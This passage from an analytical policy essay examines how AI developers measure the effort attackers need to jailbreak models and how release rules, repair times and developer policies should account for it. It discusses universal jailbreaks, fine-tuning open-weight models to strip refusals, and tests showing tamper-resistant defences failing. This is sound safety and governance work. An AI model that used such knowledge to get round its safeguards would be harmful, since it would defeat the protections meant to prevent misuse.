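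The repair time has to include the time before the developer finds out about the jailbreak. If nobody notices it for 18 days and the developer then fixes it in two, the model has been open for 20. The repair also has to block small variations of the method. If one gets past each patch after five days, the model with the 2-day repair is open 2/7, or 29%, of the time. Attackers may also keep searching while an earlier method still works. If they find a new one every 30 days regardless, a 20-day repair leaves the model open 67% of the time.

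Fixing jailbreaks quickly is most useful against harms that take a long time to carry out. Someone who needs a model's help for several months would repeatedly lose access and have to wait for a new jailbreak, while someone who needs only an hour to get working attack code can succeed even if a jailbreak works only briefly.

### Acting before the limit is reached

Clymer and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three policies. The developer tests the model before release and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T. It keeps testing during deployment, with red-teamers who may spend months on an attack and can use jailbreaks they find online or buy. If the developer predicts from these tests that risk will exceed T, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

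Because a response can take a month, the developer has to act on a worst-case forecast of how high the risk would be in a month if all the safeguards stopped working today. Suppose the limit T is $10 million of expected damage a year and the current estimate is $6 million. The developer can leave the model as it is if the forecast is $8 million, but has to act now if the forecast is $11 million, even though the current risk is still well below the limit.

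The developer makes the forecast by simulating many attackers who start at different times. When a universal jailbreak appears, attackers already at work keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. In the published example, risk takes three months to reach T after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough.

The three months come from example inputs and would differ for another model or kind of harm. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't inspire more people to try. If it does, the real increase could be faster. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

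The pre-release test also has to simulate the patching of jailbreaks after release. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in an afternoon, but a real attacker would need answers over weeks, and the developer might patch the jailbreak in that time. The hypothetical developer therefore patches during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Its experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day.

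### Disclosure and repair in practice

Published repair times are short, but they are mostly for ordinary security flaws in AI agents. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity disclosed another agent flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI fixed it four days later.

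A jailbreak can be harder to repair, because the developer may have to retrain a classifier without making it block many more harmless requests. The AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports during the 2025 tests, and the two teams met about once a week to work on them. They worked together closely before and during product launches, so this example doesn't show how long OpenAI would take to act on a stranger's report.

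Outsiders often have no good way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete process for it. Both required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement to report jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

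Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. But the agreements can bind researchers even after the fix, and it is unclear whether they let researchers warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves and decide when to act. They have a reason to understate the severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of it could help someone sue them.

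Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish the average time to fix for each model. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds and reports jailbreaks, so it would benefit from better reporting channels. Still, unless fix times are published, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is closer to the 2-day or the 20-day example.

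### Models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or patch their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

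In the repair example, R is infinite for an open-weight model, because a method that works on a downloaded copy will always work on it. Users can remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that a few harmful examples can be enough, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. People have shared thousands of modified text models with the safeguards disabled, so a later user only has to download one.

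Testing whether the released model refuses harmful requests is a poor way to measure the risk, because someone could modify the model afterward. The developer needs to know how dangerous a modified version could be and how much the modification would cost.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a similar model from scratch.

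The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the modified model improved substantially but still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss.

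In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model solved none of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network unless it received hints. The researchers fitted an effort curve to its results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many tries, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

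OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

The test specified an attacker and a budget, which most capability tests don't, but it can't give a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and better ones may have become available since. They also warn against looking only at what each release adds to existing open models. If every new model were 3% more dangerous than the last, each step would seem minor, but ten releases would raise the danger by 34%.

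### Safeguards that resist further training

Some researchers try to build safeguards into the weights so that fine-tuning can't easily remove them. They often measure how well this works in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Developers have reported that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences usually failed within several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

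O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much further in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no measurable loss of other abilities. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed.

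In money, this is still very little. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is

17 × 2 × $3 = $102.

A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more for a small extra cost. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset used in the attack and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous data could be harder to produce. If the first attacker shares the data, however, later attackers don't have to pay for it.

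The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. A second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. OpenAI also reduced the amount of biology-related text in gpt-oss's training data, by about half for some datasets, and saw no clear effect on the model's biological abilities, so filtering may have to be much more thorough to work.

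*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five defences against fine-tuning and reports that simple attacks, including some that involve no fine-tuning, can defeat such defences. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Until someone shows otherwise, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that attackers will remove the model's safeguards.

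## What should a release rule require of the curve?

A release rule has to turn an effort curve into a yes-or-no decision, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Compare release A from the earlier example with release B, which puts different safeguards on the same model. A might have a strict classifier with one weakness that takes weeks to find, while B has a looser classifier backed by close monitoring and quick bans. Both face the same 1,000 attackers as before.

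| Effort before giving up | Attackers | Chance of getting past A | Chance of getting past B | Expected events under A | Expected events under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 900 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 0.018 |
| 10 days | 90 | 2% | 4% | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 100 days | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.8 people | 22.6 people | 0.918 | 0.154 |

B lets through about twice as many attackers as A but causes only a sixth as much expected harm. Most of the people who get past B give up after a day and have little chance of causing a disaster.

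### A cap on success at one budget

The simplest rule names an attacker budget b and the highest acceptable success rate c. If s(b) is the share of attackers with that budget who get past the safeguards, the rule is

s(b) ≤ c.

The best argument for this rule is that a developer can test it directly. The developer gives each member of a red team the stated budget and counts how many succeed, without guessing how many real attackers there are or how much damage they would do. A design basis threat in nuclear security similarly defines the attacker in advance.

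The main weakness is that the rule tests only one point on the curve. A passes and B fails under a cap of 1% at one day, but the results reverse under a cap of 20% at a hundred days. A developer that knows the budget can also design for it, because safeguards that collapse on the eleventh day still pass a ten-day rule.

### A minimum cost to reach a given success rate

Another rule fixes a success rate τ and requires attackers to spend more than some amount m to reach it. If b(τ) is the smallest budget at which the success rate is at least τ, the rule is

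b(τ) > m.

A rule requiring that attackers need more than a hundred days to reach 20% success passes the same models as a cap requiring that fewer than 20% succeed within a hundred days, because the curve never falls as the budget grows.

A cap on attack success is useful because the result is an amount of effort, which a developer can compare with what an attacker would be willing to put in. The compute to 50% risk that Ehghaghi and colleagues measure is also an amount of effort, but it is an average that includes attacks that succeed early, so it doesn't exactly match a cap on success.

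The rule ignores attackers who succeed before the curve reaches τ. Suppose τ is 50%, and 40% of attackers succeed on their first attempt while the rest never do. The effort needed to reach τ is then infinite, so the model would meet any minimum effort requirement.

### A cap on expected harm

A third rule limits the expected harm that the model adds. In the notation of the expected-harm sum, it is

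Σ nᵢ × sᵢ × (hᵢ − kᵢ) × D ≤ T.

With a limit of 0.5 events, B passes and A fails. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses a rule of this type. The best argument for the rule is that it limits the outcome the public cares about, and weights each part of the curve by how many attackers are there and what they could do. Its main weakness is that nobody knows these inputs well.

A comparison between two releases can be more reliable than the risk estimate for either one. If n people would spend a hundred days on an attack, the expected number of events is 0.018 + 0.09n under A and 0.054 + 0.01n under B. B is safer if there is even one such person. Experts who disagree about whether n is 2 or 50 can therefore agree that B is safer than A. They may not agree that B is safe enough, because its expected number of events exceeds the limit of 0.5 once n reaches 45.

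The ranking can reverse for another type of harm. Suppose the misuse is a simple fraud, and anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 10% chance of carrying it out. A then leads to 1.08 expected frauds and B to 2.26, so A is safer.

### No material increase over what is already available

A fourth rule compares the world with the release to the world without it:

risk with the release − risk without the release ≤ δ.

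Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. The risk without the release includes what attackers could do with other companies' models and existing tools. Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable model, and attackers get past its safeguards 5%, 10% and 95% of the time with one, ten and a hundred days of effort. If every attacker uses whichever model is easiest to break, the rival's model leads to 1.085 expected events. Releasing A or B would not add to that number, so both pass.

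The case for this rule is that safeguards should go where they make the world safer. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says developers' safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise says that considering marginal risk keeps measures proportionate. The rule's main weakness is that its standard depends on how careful other developers are.

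### Caps at several budgets

A fifth rule sets a cap at each of several budgets, separately for each type of harm j:

sⱼ(b) ≤ cⱼ(b) for every listed budget b.

The caps are lower where the harm is worse. With caps of 1%, 5% and 20% at one, ten and a hundred days, both releases fail, because B exceeds the one-day cap and A exceeds the hundred-day cap. The best argument for this rule is that a developer can't pass by doing well at only one budget.

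A regulator could derive the caps from a limit on expected harm. Suppose the limit is 0.3 events, shared equally among the three groups of attackers. Each group may then cause 0.1 events, and dividing this by the number it would cause without safeguards gives the caps:

- 1 day: 0.1 / 0.9 = 11%
- 10 days: 0.1 / 0.9 = 11%
- 100 days: 0.1 / 1.0 = 10%

B meets all three caps, while A fails the last. The caps are nearly equal because each group would cause about the same harm without safeguards.

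If a successful attack did ten times as much damage, each cap would have to be ten times lower to keep expected damage the same. A regulator that especially wants to avoid disasters can lower the caps further. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit of 10⁻⁵/N² per year for accidents that kill 10 × N people. That allows an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred.

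The main weakness is the amount of testing required. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of hundred-day attackers succeed, a developer would need 29 hundred-day attempts that all fail, or 2,900 days of work. For a cap of 1%, it would need nearly 30,000 days. Adding caps also increases false alarms. With 12 caps and a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, a safe release would fail at least one cap 46% of the time if the errors were independent.

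Fixed shares can also be too rigid. A release that stopped everyone except 20% of hundred-day attackers would cause 0.2 expected events, which is below the overall limit of 0.3, but it would still exceed the 10% cap.

### How the rules disagree

The table applies an example of each rule to the two releases.

| Rule | Example limit | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at one budget | 1% at one day | Passes | Fails |
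| Cap at one budget | 20% at a hundred days | Fails | Passes |
| Minimum cost | More than a hundred days to reach 50% | Fails | Passes |
| Cap on expected harm | 0.5 events | Fails | Passes |
| No material increase | 0.1 extra events, with the weaker rival available | Passes | Passes |
| Caps at several budgets | 1%, 5% and 20% at one, ten and a hundred days | Fails | Fails |

These examples produce every possible pair of verdicts, although the model, the safeguards and the attackers never change. A developer that chose its rule after seeing the test results could therefore justify releasing either version.

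### When attackers can choose the weakest model

The comparison with other available models can make strong safeguards seem pointless. In the example with the weaker rival, the total is 1.085 expected events whether the developer releases A, B or nothing, so the money it spends on safeguards prevents no harm.

This conclusion holds only if attackers switch models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may stay with a famous model because nobody has publicised what a lesser-known one can do, and an open model may be hard to set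 up.

Even a minority of attackers who wouldn't switch to another model can change which releases pass. Suppose 20% of attackers in each group would use only this developer's model and would cause no harm without it. Release A would then add 0.18 expected events and release B would add 0.03. With a limit of 0.1, only release B would pass.

The rule can also lower standards when every developer follows it. Suppose four developers offer equally capable models with B's safeguards, and each attacker chooses the model that is easiest to break with their budget. The total is 0.154 expected events. One developer then switches to A's safeguards, perhaps after misjudging the risk. The hundred-day attackers move to that model, the other attackers stay where they are, and the total rises to 0.954.

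The other three developers can now make the same change without adding risk, so the rule allows it. Once all four have A's safeguards, the total is 0.918. No developer can reduce it alone, and the first to return to B would raise it slightly, to 0.954, because the less persistent attackers would have an easier target. If all four returned together, the total would fall back to 0.154.

Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. They also describe the slower decline that Wallace and colleagues warned about for open models, in which many small increases in risk add up. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get around a limit on each step by taking several smaller steps. Limiting how fast each developer may increase risk would not solve this, since ten companies each adding 1% a month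 would together add 10%.

The estimate of how much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If nobody could cause the disaster without AI, release A adds 0.918 expected events against the first baseline and none against the second. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. If the baseline stays fixed, the estimate includes the accumulated risk from many small increases.

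The comparison is also hard to make accurately. A developer has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, often from public statements. Williams and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic was not sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. Developers are likely to know even less about rivals' models, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that a rival's safeguards are weak.

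There is a moral objection too. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that taking precautions at that mine alone would not have prevented the cancer. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable, and they might treat AI developers the same way.

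Developers have tried to limit these problems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI's minimum still falls whenever the weakest rival's safeguards do. By contrast, Anthropic has committed to matching a competitor's more effective measures if it can do so at similar cost, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

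Comparing a model with existing ones may be more useful for deciding how closely to examine its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. It also warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm the model could cause later. A developer could use the comparison this way and still set a separate limit on total risk.

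### What strict safeguards cost

None of the five formulas includes the cost of blocking legitimate work. Suppose a stricter version of B halves every success rate, which lowers the expected number of events from 0.154 to 0.077. If each event does $100 million of damage, the stricter version prevents $7.7 million of expected damage a year. If it also blocks 2 million more harmless requests, each costing the user $5 in lost time, the total cost is $10 million. The stricter version is not worth it by this calculation, but it would be if each event did $1 billion of damage.

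This is one reason to set different caps for different harms. The extra blocking that is reasonable for mass-casualty weapons may be excessive for petty fraud. A regulator could also give more weight to safety, as Britain's ALARP duty does for workplace risks. Either way, developers would have to measure how often their safeguards block legitimate users, preferably for each profession, because an average of 1% could include a rate of 20% for security researchers.

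Blocking defenders can also increase harm. Someone trying to repair a computer system may need to ask the same questions as someone trying to break into it. Suppose a stricter safeguard prevents three cyberattacks a year but stops defenders from finding flaws that attackers then use in five others. Total harm rises, even though the attackers' effort curve has improved.

Clymer and colleagues leave this effect out of their safety case but explain how to include it. Better defences reduce an attacker's chance of success or the damage from each success, rather than increasing the time needed to get past the safeguards. A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe overall even if some people misuse it. The developer would need evidence that defenders had used the model to fix flaws, because finding flaws without fixing them doesn't protect anyone.

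Giving defenders a model first can avoid part of the trade-off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release with one in which defenders get the new model while attackers still use the previous generation. Defenders benefit from having the better model. When both sides improve equally, attacks intensify and defenders are no better off. The result is theoretical and its inputs are uncertain, but it suggests that the public version and the version for trusted users should have separate limits. A test of the trusted version would have to include the effort an attacker needs to steal or fake a trusted account.

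### Should a limit on risk decide releases?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a limit on risk inform release decisions but not yet decide them. A company first chooses how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and works backwards to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

A developer could set caps on an effort curve in the same way. The limit of 0.3 expected events above produced caps of 10% and 11%, and a red team could test whether a model stays under them. The developer would use the uncertain estimate of harm once, to set the caps, and would then decide each release based on attack success rates, which testers can measure. The caps would still be wrong if the estimate was wrong, so the developer would have to revise them as evidence about attackers changed.

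Choosing a risk limit in advance prevents a company from looking at its risk estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards instead of locking in today's methods. The main argument against relying on such a limit is that there have been few incidents to learn from, so risk estimates depend heavily on models and expert judgement. To make it harder for companies to bias the estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that none can see how their answer will affect the decision.

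Another objection is that setting a limit requires difficult moral choices, such as how much to spend to save a life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

In their proposal, exceeding the limit might require the company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. It would not automatically stop the release. The company could also keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the model's benefits were large. This flexibility makes sense when estimates are poor, but it allows some of the after-the-fact reasoning that a limit is meant to prevent.

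Later work has put more emphasis on the problems with capability thresholds. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that the strength of the resulting safeguards is hard to justify because these thresholds aren't directly tied to specific harms. But they also warn that numerical risk scores can give a false sense of precision, and they doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with so much uncertainty and so many hard-to-quantify harms.

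Jackson and colleagues are more favourable to numbers, which they think can make thresholds testable. They add that a threshold means little unless crossing it leads to a decision, such as restricting deployment or halting development. Many existing limits are incomplete in a more basic way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one policy at 10% for how well it states the acceptable level of risk. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no probability, so nobody can check whether a release stays within the limit.

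The case for caution about harm estimates still looks strong, since estimates from the SaferAI models of cyber risk could differ by more than a factor of ten depending on who supplied the inputs. But this caution applies mainly to claims that total risk is low enough. Harm estimates can already help a developer choose between safeguards like A's and B's, which a capability threshold alone cannot do.

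### Who should choose the attacker?

A developer would prefer a rule about one-day attackers if its safeguards resemble A's, and one about hundred-day attackers if they resemble B's. Whoever chooses the attacker's effort level for the rule may therefore decide which model passes.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The same reasoning applies to choosing which attacker a release rule should assume. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the FAA already decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, an internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

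Governments also have some of the necessary information. Their intelligence agencies may know how many groups are seeking a weapon and how skilled they are, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them. It would be sensible for a government to specify the attackers and the caps, the developer to measure the curve, and an independent tester to check the result. The government would need considerable expertise to do this well, and attackers in other countries might not resemble those it knows best.

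The government would also have to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might fit companies' yearly planning, but point out that it would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If the government divides one limit into several, each should be stricter than the original. US regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. If they had allowed 100 in a million for each danger, the total permitted risk would have been about three times as high.

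### The margin for measurement error

A measured success rate can be below the cap by luck. Suppose the cap is 10% at a hundred days of effort and one of 30 red-teamers succeeds. The measured rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. A cautious rule would require this upper limit to be below the cap, so the release would fail. With one success among 46 red-teamers, the upper limit would be just below 10% and the release would pass.

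With this margin, a developer will also reject many releases that are safe enough. If the true success rate is 5%, half the permitted rate, 46 attempts have only a 32% chance of producing no more than one success. The developer can reduce these mistakes by testing more, but hundred-day attempts are expensive. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. It is then reasonable to reject more safe releases to avoid approving a dangerous one.

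Larger samples don't correct errors that affect every test. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of successful attacks. With that miss rate, a measured success rate of 8% would mean a true rate of about 10.5%, which is over the cap. Attackers may also have better tools in six months than the red team had. If the developer expects those tools to halve the effort an attack takes, it could test at 200 days to see whether the model will meet the 100-day cap. OpenAI similarly treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

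Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins when they apply capability thresholds. But if developers add a hidden margin to every input, the margins multiply. Tripling the estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would do makes the expected harm 27 times as large. It is clearer to use the best estimate for each input and add one stated margin at the end, so that outsiders can see how much of a rejection comes from the evidence and how much from caution.

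## What do developers' policies and the law require now?

Leading AI developers publish policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards and how the company will decide whether to release it. A release rule based on effort has to specify the attacker, the amount of effort, and who decides whether the model meets the rule. The policies usually describe the attacker, seldom quantify the effort, and leave the decision to the company's own executives. The main laws in Europe and the United States require developers to write and follow such policies, but let them choose the amount of effort.

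### Anthropic's recommendations and commitments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) lists, for each dangerous ability, what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do and, separately, what it plans to do whatever its competitors do. Anthropic does not commit to following the first list unless other developers do too.

| Dangerous ability | Attacker | Recommendation for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
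|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks | Protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 |
| Help with novel weapons | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Even these teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | The same minimum strength, applied to more kinds of request, plus advice to policymakers |
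| Automating AI research | Anyone, including teams backed by leading states | As for novel weapons, with protection against the company's own staff as well | Ambitious security projects, and an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug-bounty participants together |

The phrase "reliably, sustainably circumvent" fits an effort curve fairly well. A jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts isn't reliable, and one that the developer patches the next day isn't sustainable. But Anthropic gives no figure for either word, so reviewers could disagree about safeguards that an expert can break in 7 hours. One might accept them because the developer would soon patch the jailbreak, while another might reject them because the expert could find the next one in another 7 hours.

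Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace a type of specialist that may number only in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023, so a model can cross the threshold even if a rival already offers something similar.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much stricter for novel weapons than for known ones, but its own commitment is only slightly stricter, promising the same minimum strength for more kinds of request. For known weapons, the company expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. It makes no similar prediction for novel weapons.

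The minimum is also hard to express as an amount of attacker effort. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers from May 2025. Attack tools have improved since then, so classifiers that are only as robust as those could take less effort to break today. The goal for the internal red team is easier to test, because Anthropic could give its staff and the bug-bounty participants the same model and compare the jailbreaks they find.

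Earlier versions of the policy contained more numbers, but for tests of dangerous abilities, not for safeguards. They required Anthropic to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and to leave a sixfold margin before a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers, because specific methods can become outdated.

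The company had also found the old rules hard to follow. In a review from the same month, kept in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), it reported that some tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and could not yet predict such margins with confidence. A numerical rule for safeguards would also be hard to follow if testers couldn't measure the quantity it limits.

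### From a company's own risk to the industry's

Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

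This argument has the weaknesses of any comparison with competitors. The main one is that the least careful developer can set the standard. As checks, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that analyses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge a significant risk even if Anthropic's contribution to the industry's total risk is small.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the comparison to justify continuing, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report.

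Anthropic also promises to delay development or release in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises cover only models that can automate AI research, so they exclude a model that could help someone make a weapon but couldn't automate research.

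### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

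Much therefore depends on what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficient" means in practice. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance, meaning how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It argues that without one, the framework isn't much of a commitment.

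OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company applied the framework to its first Critical model. For biology, OpenAI considers a novice working with a known pathogen at the High level and an expert working on a novel pathogen at the Critical level. It also examines how obstacles differ between lone attackers, groups, state programmes and insiders.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Its scenarios are a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort the attack would take.

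OpenAI also describes the strength of its safeguards in terms of the attacker's effort. It worries less about a single harmful answer in biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to their problems. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". It thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and wants them to take "considerable time and effort" to find. It doesn't say how many hours or dollars that means.

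The company measures part of an effort curve. Automated attackers hold long conversations with Astra, adapt to its answers and get n attempts. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

OpenAI plotted Astra's success rate against n and found the model more robust than earlier ones. But the company set no required success rate for any budget, so the curve did not serve as a release rule. The test also left out the classifiers and other safeguards that users face, so it can't show how much effort a real attacker would need.

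OpenAI's results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts suggest that it doesn't decide releases by a single refusal rate either. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, refused 81.3% and 73.0%. All three have further safeguards, which this test also left out. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attack programs wrote the prompts to get past earlier models.

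One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the attacking models' own computation. An attacker wouldn't necessarily have to spend as much. The red-teaming found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing cyberattacks, but OpenAI doesn't report how much computation each one took to find.

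The testers also had advantages over real attackers, because they could see the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks they found. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

### The missing standard for Critical safeguards

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Critics call this circular because OpenAI sets the standard and had not published one before it needed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the company had not worked out its response to Critical abilities.

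OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks, was still holding back its largest planned run, and would revise the framework. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra under new security requirements. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

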